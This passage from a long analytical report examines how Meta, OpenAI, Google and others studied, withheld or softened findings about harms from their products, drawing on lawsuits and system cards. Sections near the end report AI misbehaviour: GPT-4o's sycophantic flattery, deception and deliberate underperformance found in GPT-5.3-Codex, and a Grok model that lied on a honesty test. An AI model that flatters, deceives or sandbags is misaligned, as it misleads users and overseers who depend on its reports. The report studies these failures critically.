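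In practice, some teenagers would see many such posts and others none. The example shows that a large share of users can see such posts in a given week even if the posts make up a tiny share of views. Meta replied that its surveys and its published figures measure different things, and that the surveys had led to features such as warnings on hurtful comments. Both points may be true. But Meta had both measures and regularly published the more reassuring one, which would have misled a parent who wanted to know how likely a child was to have a bad experience.

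*Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Béjar testified to a Tennessee jury on July 28 about one of Meta's largest internal studies, apparently this survey. He said Meta had stopped the study's key findings from being shared even among its employees and never disclosed them to parents or the public. The following month, he testified at a federal trial in Oakland that internal studies found much higher rates of harmful experiences than Meta acknowledged publicly, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

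If Béjar is right about the restrictions, Meta suppressed this finding, because someone at the company decided who could see the results. Junior staff may well have been silent because they had never seen them, which is also why most Philip Morris employees were silent about that company's Cologne laboratory.

Lawyers for the states used a similar comparison against Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. They accused him of promoting "Take a Break", a feature that prompted teenagers to close the app, when very few of them used it. This charge is narrower than one of hiding harm and should be easier to prove, because it requires only Meta's usage figures and the dates of the public statements.

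### Project Mercury

Court filings made public in November 2025, in a lawsuit by US school districts, describe a 2020 experiment called Project Mercury, which Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook or Instagram. According to Meta documents quoted in the filings, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

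This design can provide better evidence about causes than asking teenagers what they blame for their feelings, because it changes what people do and measures what follows. Its weakness is that participants know they have quit. Those who expect Facebook to be bad for them may feel better just because of that expectation, and researchers cannot use a placebo to rule this out.

The school districts allege that Meta ended the project after seeing these results and told staff that negative media coverage had tainted the findings. They also allege that employees privately assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, that the findings were valid. One employee reportedly worried that keeping quiet would resemble what tobacco companies had done. According to the filings, Meta later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

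Meta says that it stopped the study because the method was flawed and that the plaintiffs rely on selected quotations. Its spokesman Andy Stone argued that the study had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. This is a serious objection, but also a reason to run a better study, one that compares people who began with different beliefs about Facebook or measures something less sensitive to expectations, such as sleep. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues had already reported in a 2020 paper that people who left Facebook for four weeks had slightly higher well-being, so Meta's result was neither surprising nor obviously a fluke.

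Meta is accused of both suppressing a finding, since it did not publish the result, and deliberately avoiding further evidence, since it called off the work that might have confirmed it. The dates of the objections would help settle which explanation is right. If Meta's scientists worried about expectations before they saw the data, the company's account is much more plausible.

The statement to Congress was about teenage girls, while the study's reported result was about people who stopped using Facebook. Meta could truthfully have said that it had no estimate for girls, although a candid answer would have mentioned the experiment.

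### Virtual reality

In September 2025, current and former Meta researchers told Congress and the Washington Post that the company had interfered with research on children who used its virtual-reality headsets. A newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight, *Google’s Slap on the Wrist, New Meta Whistleblowers Make Waves*, summarizes their claims that after Haugen's leak, Meta told lawyers to use attorney-client privilege to conceal sensitive research and told researchers to avoid phrases such as "violates the law".

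The most specific claim concerned an interview with a family in Germany. A mother said she did not let her sons deal with strangers in virtual reality. Her teenage son then told the researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Two researchers said their manager had ordered them to delete the recording and written record of what the teenager said. One of the two, Jason Sattizahn, and a former colleague, Cayce Savage, testified about Meta's research to a Senate subcommittee that month.

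One family's experience cannot show how common such approaches are, but the interview gave Meta a clear reason to find out. If lawyers then kept staff from asking, Meta deliberately avoided studying how common the problem was. Deleting what the teenager said would also have suppressed evidence, though a single report is not a finding about the product.

Meta called the allegations a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. It said privacy rules required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. It also said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in this part of the business.

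The privacy rules may justify deleting the recording, but they are a weaker reason to delete the substance of what the teenager said, because a researcher could have noted that adults had propositioned a young child without identifying anyone. US privacy law also gives companies a motive to avoid learning that young children use their services, because the operator of a general-audience service takes on duties under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act once it has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child under 13.

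The 180 studies are good evidence that Meta did not stop its research. But the whistleblowers' complaint was about what lawyers removed from studies, and the number of approved studies is not evidence about that. The rejected proposals and the lawyers' edits would be better evidence, though Meta may be able to withhold some of those edits as privileged.

### Two verdicts and a settlement

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In Santa Fe, jurors found that it had willfully broken New Mexico's consumer protection law. Prokop (2026), in *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case*, reports that they applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 37,500 users on two counts, one for misrepresenting the platforms' safety and one for "unconscionable practices":

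2 × 37,500 × $5,000 = $375 million

The state had asked for more than $2 billion. Meta said it would appeal and that it was open about how hard it is to find and remove harmful content.

In the Los Angeles case, a young woman said Instagram and YouTube had harmed her. The jury had to consider whether the platforms were designed to addict children and whether the companies had failed to warn families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million* (2026). The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* reports that the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta has since settled with two more teenagers whose claims were about to go to trial, and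 with the first school district chosen for trial.

The judge refused to end the case without a trial, according to California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026), and the trial began in Oakland on August 18. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of a larger group of states to try their claims. The parties settled on August 26, and the judge approved the agreement within hours. Meta denied the states' allegations. Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories among the parties. They included Tennessee, so the settlement also covered the claims Béjar had testified about there in July. Texas reached a separate agreement, which brought the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate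 Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

The main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Meta owes less than $13 billion unless Google and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay about $5.3 billion each (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). The four states had sought roughly $200 billion in penalties. Meta must also, by default, limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction.

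None of the terms that the states announced requires Meta to study harm to young users or to publish such studies. Three of them come close, according to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

- An independent auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", make regular reports and be able to take concerns to the attorneys general.
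- An injunction forbids Meta to make further false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features.
- Meta must maintain, review and improve its existing measures for protecting teenagers from harmful content.

The auditor may learn of research that Meta would prefer to keep private, but only if someone has done that research. Meta can comply with the injunction by telling the truth about its safety features or by saying less about them.

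New Mexico did not join the settlement. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the terms were weaker than the protections his state had won in court, which include a ban on romantic and sexualized conversations between Meta's AI chatbots and minors. EPIC, a privacy group, reported a further judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta in a related New Mexico case that August. A later $25 billion penalty in the state was for misleading Facebook users about data privacy and hate speech, and was unrelated to research on young people.

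One jury has accepted the general claim that Meta misled the public about safety, subject to appeal, but no court has ruled on any of the four episodes individually. Juries do not usually say which document persuaded them, and the Oakland trial ended in a settlement before its jury could decide anything. Béjar testified under oath, as did the whistleblowers who spoke to the Senate. Meta accepts that it ran Project Mercury and stopped it, but that it buried the study is still only alleged.

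### Whether the verdicts discourage research

EPIC says the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which they obtained through discovery. Meta had studied young users more thoroughly than the law required, and its opponents used the results against it in court. Another company might conclude that it should never do such research.

The best evidence for this worry is the whistleblowers' testimony that lawyers restricted what they could ask and record. In October 2021, the New York Times also reported that Facebook was closing some internal discussion groups on platform safety to most employees to prevent leaks. That may have stopped some leaks, but it also made organizational silence more likely, because fewer people could connect findings from different teams.

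All of this happened years before any jury ruled, so the verdicts cannot have caused it. Haugen's leak and the fear of lawsuits are more likely causes. The testimony supports the broader claim that companies restrict research once outsiders have used it against them, and verdicts probably have this effect too. But there has been little time to observe it since March 2026, and nobody outside Meta can yet compare the studies it approved before and after the verdicts.

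The usual reply is that Meta was liable for what it hid and failed to fix, not for doing research. The law largely supports this. In a ruling reproduced by FindLaw, the federal judge allowed much of the states' case to proceed because an alleged campaign of deception about addiction and mental harm fits the states' laws against deceptive practices. In New Mexico, half of the penalty, or $187.5 million, was for misrepresentation. A company that published its findings, or at least did not contradict them, would have had a good defense against that half of the penalty.

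The reply is less convincing about unconscionable practices. A jury can find a practice unconscionable even if the company was open about it, and a study showing that managers knew of the harm makes that finding more likely. This gives companies the incentive to stay ignorant that Wagner described.

Ignorance protects a company less against a negligence verdict like the one in Los Angeles, because a plaintiff can win without an internal study if outside research and complaints had already made the danger clear. By the time these cases reached juries, academics had been publishing research about social media and teenagers for years, and a company that had done no research of its own would have struggled to claim it had no warning. Skipping research protects a company most when the risk is new and few outsiders are studying it.

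AI developers are closer to that position, especially on the effects of long-term use. They have to test what a model can do, but they can build a chatbot without following its users for a year and measuring their mood. A developer's lawyer could read the Meta cases as a reason not to run such a study, or as a reason to run it, publish it and act on the result. The second reading fits the verdicts better, but following it is more expensive if the study finds harm.

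Meta's net profit in the quarter before the settlement was about $16 billion, nearly as much as the maximum it will pay the main group of states over ten years. Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow". A company that compares it with the revenue at stake may decide that neither doing research nor hiding it costs much. A duty to run particular studies would change that calculation more directly than a larger penalty, but the settlement did not create such a duty.

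## What AI companies study, measure and publish

An AI developer can learn a good deal about its users without a year-long study, because their conversations pass through its servers. It can log what people type and how the model replies, see how often each person returns, and run classifiers, which are programs that automatically flag messages on a given subject. Outside researchers can see almost none of this data.

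### What routine operation reveals

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies are more likely than most to detect harm in the ordinary course of business. Other manufacturers have to decide to collect data on how their products affect people, but many technology products collect it automatically. Content moderation, for example, shows a platform's staff which kinds of harmful posts appear and how often. Non-disclosure agreements and publication rules keep what the staff learn inside the company.

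Having chat logs weakens a company's claim that it didn't know about a risk, but the claim can still be true if no one has searched the logs for that risk. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. It also reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. If that is right, OpenAI had the evidence but had not studied the risk, because it did not know what the conversations contained.

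Developers cannot use cost as an excuse for not looking, because they can run a classifier over a sample of old conversations fairly cheaply, whereas an animal cancer test took years. But a firm may still prefer not to know, as the firm in the earlier numerical example did even when the study was free. A developer that has the logs, has received worrying complaints and still does not look is in a much weaker position than one that only has the logs.

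Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest, based on the leaks so far, that companies have probably suppressed much more research. That is possible, but people tend to leak the worst documents they have, so leaks are a poor guide to the rest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also list Exxon among the companies that chose not to disclose findings, although its scientists published theirs in journals.

### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

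On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave the first public estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
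| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation that equates 0.07% with 560,000 people. That implies about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each problem and how the model should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a team under Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, analyzed a statistical sample of conversations.

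Counting rare events this way is difficult because even a good classifier produces many false alarms. If p is the true share of users with a problem, r is the share of them that the system catches, and f is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, then

flagged share = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 0.07% of users have the problem, and the system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 have the problem and the system catches 560 of them, but it also flags about 1,000 people who do not. The flagged share is then about 0.16%, more than twice the true share. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives, but it did not give its error rates or say whether it had corrected for them. It called the figures an initial analysis that might change materially.

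The yearly share also can't be calculated from the weekly share alone. If the same people showed suicidal signs every week, they would make up 0.15% of users over a year. If they were different people each week and the user base stayed the same, the share would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%.

The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since some people in any large population are suicidal. How often the model responded badly would be better evidence about the product. OpenAI said that in conversations about suicide and self-harm, responses falling short of its standards had dropped by an estimated 65%, but it did not say what the rate had been. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, for example, or from 1% to 0.35%.

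OpenAI did publish scores from deliberately difficult tests. On the suicide and self-harm test, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. On the test covering psychosis, mania and delusions, the updated model scored 92% and the previous version 27%. The 27% score was unflattering for a model that had been ChatGPT's default, but OpenAI published it only once it had a better model to announce. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar habit at social media companies, which publish the fixes that worked and leave out those that didn't.

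### When OpenAI could first have made them

OpenAI had some of the necessary tools a year earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the launch of a new voice feature in May 2024 prompted the company's first study of this kind. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes the 25 classifiers built for it. Each classifier gives a language model a written question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence on the model. The other 20 look for more specific signs and run only if a related broad classifier has found something.

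The researchers ran these classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. OpenAI could therefore have roughly estimated emotional reliance by the end of 2024, although the classifiers covered only English and the researchers had checked them against only a small set of examples. None of the five broad themes was suicide or psychosis, but the same method would have allowed questions about both.

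By September 2, 2025, OpenAI was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a more careful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI could therefore detect such signs eight weeks before it published the estimates. In October, the company listed its "longstanding" safety metrics for suicide and self-harm among the tests it runs on new models. Those tests measure how a model responds, not how many users are in danger.

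If the sample that Heidecke's team analyzed was the first count, OpenAI published within three months of making it, which is a fairly short *disclosure lag* (the time between a company learning of a problem and telling those affected, a regulator or the public). It is not known whether anyone at OpenAI made an earlier count and, if so, what it showed and who saw it. An earlier estimate that executives chose to withhold would be a suppressed finding. Without evidence of one, the record before August 2025 fits an unstudied risk better. Ten months later, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still cited the 0.15% figure.

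### Gaps in the published research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers what companies publish rather than what they could know. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 with authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or six leading US universities. Most came from OpenAlex, an open research database. The researchers added papers and research posts from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites but left out system cards.

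Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords to find possible safety papers, then used an OpenAI model to check each one and sort the 1,178 that remained into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their number of authors, so that a company with one employee among dozens of authors would not get full credit.

Company research concentrated on work done before a product's release, mainly testing models and training them to behave as intended. In a separate keyword search, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers touched on any of the subjects that matter once people are using the product. The last two columns below divide the counts by each group's total output, about 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

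| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Effects on behavior | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

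Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks. Their numbers support that for medicine and misinformation, but relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and about effects on behavior nearly as often. Neither group had a paper on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, though that is more understandable for universities, which lack the logs.

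The behavioral search was also narrow. Its keywords included "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", but not "loneliness", "dependence" or "suicide". None of the keywords appear in the title or abstract of Phang and colleagues' study, so the search would have missed the most relevant paper OpenAI has published on the subject.

A gap in the literature may mean that nobody at the company did the research, which need not be sinister. Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives, but they also point to a school of thought whose followers worry more about future catastrophes than about present products. A researcher who holds that view may sincerely prefer to work on something else. The company may instead have done the research and not published it. OpenAI had suicide metrics before October 2025, for example, but a search for papers could not have shown what they measured. Or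 outsiders may have covered the subject, leaving the company little reason to repeat their work.

Strauss and colleagues want accredited researchers to have access to privacy-protected usage data, with legal protection for the companies that provide it. This would help with the first two possibilities, because outsiders could study the risk whether or not the company had done so. The legal protection would partly address Wagner's worry that a company's own research will be used against it in court.

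### Google's review of sensitive topics

Most large companies require *publication review*, the internal approval of research before staff may publish it. In 2020 Google added a round for "sensitive topics", according to *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or bias in Google's own services. Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

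A Google manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what people see on services such as YouTube. The manager added that this did not mean hiding the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The final version said instead that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and the researchers removed every reference to Google's products.

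Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the researchers removed a discussion of the legal risks, and Google published the rest. A company's lawyers could reasonably ask for that cut, which left the finding intact. The recommendation paper is more troubling because its message changed. But Reuters described concerns in a draft, not measurements of harm on YouTube, so this looks more like pressure to downplay a risk than a suppressed finding.

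Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on AI ethics, left in December 2020. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper arguing that AI that mimics language could disadvantage marginalized groups. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who then oversaw Google's research, said the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. He also said the company had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year and was trying to improve its reviews. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics process. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract published work. This differs from Gebru's account and leaves out Google's.

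Google declined to comment on the review process. Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, said that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to their quality would be censorship. A year later, an opinion piece in The Next Web, *Google channels Big Tobacco with dystopian research censorship* (2021), made a more serious accusation. Drawing on Business Insider interviews, it reported that lawyers had crossed out references to "fairness" and "bias", and that scientists had been told to change their results. Changing results would be suppression, but that claim comes from an unnamed researcher, and the piece does not identify the paper.

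### Slower releases at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tightened its internal review and imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing (passage quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026).

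Much of this is ordinary commercial secrecy. Google invented and published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and competitors then built products on it. But researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had also held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Competition is a better reason for hiding a technique than for hiding a weakness that affects users. The same researchers said that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too, so protecting Google's image cannot have been the only motive.

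Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023. They suggest that competition and the laboratory's shift toward products contributed. Reports from 2026 describe a broader change but do not identify any withheld findings. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* said that companies were keeping private some research they might once have shared. Nolan reported that about two researchers or advanced engineers now joined DeepMind for every one who left, down from 12 in 2023. The firm that compiled the figures thought the publication rules might have contributed, but staff also mentioned pay, morale and stock in competing companies.

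### Departures from OpenAI's economics team

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relied on reporting by Wired. Wired's sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's negative economic effects and that at least one other member of his team had left. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, addressed the concerns in an internal message.

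OpenAI says publicly that it studies both sides. In *The “How” and “Why”*, its economics team explains how it chooses its subjects and says that AI already does some valuable work as well as or better than trained professionals. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, published in 2026, warned against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. It put 18% of US jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term, according to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*.

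OpenAI probably did not ban all bad economic news, since it published that figure, but it presented the figure as a reply to gloomier forecasts and released it after the departures. Cunningham complained about which research the team could publish, and the public accounts do not identify a particular result that OpenAI withheld. Showing suppression would require a draft containing a finding and the name of whoever stopped its publication.

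Fortune (2024) reported an earlier dispute of this kind at OpenAI, in which Sam Altman criticized Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company. The paper had already come out, so the episode is evidence of pressure on authors rather than of withheld findings.

### Unfavorable results that companies published

Companies do sometimes publish results that hurt them. Strauss and colleagues cite work from Anthropic showing that people, and the models trained on their preferences, sometimes favor a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. They also cite safety tests by Google DeepMind in which persuasion was rated a higher risk than hacking.

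OpenAI published the closest counterpart to Meta's research on young users, a study by Phang and colleagues. The researchers ran their classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users, and followed 981 people in a 28-day trial that randomly assigned them different versions of ChatGPT and instructions for using it. In both the trial and the wider data, the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt less socially connected. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

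Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with a voice version had better emotional well-being. People who used ChatGPT longer had worse outcomes, but participants largely chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to longer use rather than the reverse.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the study and releasing the classifier questions for others to use. But because of the study, the company could not plausibly deny from spring 2025 onward that it had reason to suspect some users were becoming dependent on ChatGPT, which is the drawback of research that Wagner warned about.

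The trial was far too small to detect the rarest and most serious problems. OpenAI later estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning. At those rates, a group of 981 people would contain on average about 0.7 people with the former and 1.5 with the latter. To find out whether long conversations make such people worse, OpenAI would need to follow a much larger group over time, and it is one of the few organizations with enough users to do so.

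## Checking system cards against what the developer had found

OpenAI could choose whether and when to publish its study of how people use ChatGPT for emotional support. Developers have less discretion with a system card, because it should come out with the model it describes. Outsiders can therefore use the release date to compare what a developer published with what it already knew.

### How to make the comparison

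1. List every internal finding that has become known, with its date and source.
2. Check that the finding and the card concern the same version of the model. Developers may keep training a model until shortly before release, so an early result may no longer hold.
3. Find the passage in the card that covers the finding.
4. Mark the finding as reported, softened, omitted or not yet known at release.
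5. Record any reason the developer gave for an omission, such as the danger of helping attackers.

A finding is softened if the system card reports it in wording that downplays it. Every card is a summary, so leaving out a detail counts as softening only if the detail would change a careful reader's view of the risk. Omitting a finding entirely does not prove suppression, because the people who wrote the card may never have heard of it.

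The first step is usually the hardest, because outsiders see few internal findings. If they know of a finding only from the card, they will always mark it "reported", which doesn't show whether the card left anything out. Useful entries come from other sources, such as a later admission, another of the company's documents, a lawsuit, or a reviewer who has seen the files.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

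In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on April 25. By April 27 OpenAI could see a problem, and it began to withdraw the update the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over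 the testers.

The testers were uneasy before the launch, so leaving this out of a system card would have counted as an omission, but the update had no card. OpenAI writes system cards for "big new launches" and had expected this update to be subtle. It admitted that its release notes also contained too little information.

By OpenAI's account, it did not yet know about the sycophancy at release. Nobody had explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, and no pre-launch test measured it. But it was an unstudied risk that OpenAI had reason to look into, because staff had been discussing it for some time. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it had not yet made their work part of its pre-launch checks.

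OpenAI is the only source for what its testers thought. Its account is more believable because it is unflattering, but it omits how many testers objected and their exact words. "Slightly off" could summarize their view fairly or understate a stronger warning. OpenAI promised to treat this kind of behavior as a reason to block future launches, and to list known limitations even for small updates.

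### Late and missing cards

By early April 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users without a model card. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google therefore had results it had not published. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities.

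The longer report seems to have appeared in late June. That August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. The company told Fortune (2025) that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and other outside testers. This reply did not address the lawmakers' complaint, which was about late publication rather than skipped tests. Nothing public suggests that Google was hiding a bad result, but for several weeks people using the model had only the company's word that it was safe.

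Fortune reported that OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, released the same month, because it was "not a frontier model". That is a reasonable argument about dangers that grow with a model's abilities, such as help with weapons, but a model can behave badly without being at the frontier, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o a few days later.

A system card for the wrong version of a model can be as unhelpful as a missing one. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing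 evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations, and said these confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, suspects from the timing and the scores that Deep Think was already running on the new model. This contradicts Google's account. If Gallagher is right, Google had pointed users to tests of a different model. Either way, Google said it had additional results and did not publish them with the update.

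### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required at each level of danger. The Midas Project complained that the framework also required protections against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. The watchdog alleged a breach of a new California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

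OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had itself called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed.

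Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified the rule before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI does fairly well on disclosure alone. The critics drew much of their case from its own system card, which OpenAI released with the model. But some passages of the card are more reassuring than others on the same subject.

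| More reassuring passage | Less reassuring passage |
|---|---|
| The launch is "activating the associated safeguards" | Monitoring of OpenAI's internal use of the model would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of that use |
| No evidence yet of the long-range autonomy that sabotage would require | Hacking tests suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and OpenAI has no robust test for long-range autonomy |
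| No evidence yet of a tendency to escape or to sabotage research | The outside tester Apollo Research found low but non-zero rates of deception, and some deliberate underperformance |

None of these pairs is a flat contradiction. A model can be more autonomous than its predecessors and still not autonomous enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's wording is hardest to defend in the second row, because an absence of evidence means little without a good test. OpenAI could more accurately have said that it could not yet measure long-range autonomy well, so the reassuring version counts as mild softening. A reader who stopped at the introduction would also have missed the dispute about safeguards.

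OpenAI described the cyber safeguards section of its system card as a public summary of an internal report, and said the full report contained details that could help attackers. That is a plausible reason for leaving material out, but outsiders cannot tell from the card whether OpenAI withheld anything else.

In July 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI's models, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment. Anything the incident revealed counts against the February card only if OpenAI already knew it in February.

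A company can also break a safety promise without hiding the result. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The excuse is weak, but Gallagher does not accuse xAI of concealing the score.

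### A survey at Anthropic

The clearest case of softening involves Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, because the company described the same survey in two documents. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model was too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests to be useful, so the argument rested mainly on a survey in which 16 employees judged whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

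Anthropic reported in the model's system card that five of the 16 participants had at first given worrying answers. Three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. After contacting those five, Anthropic said they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the risk report, it wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

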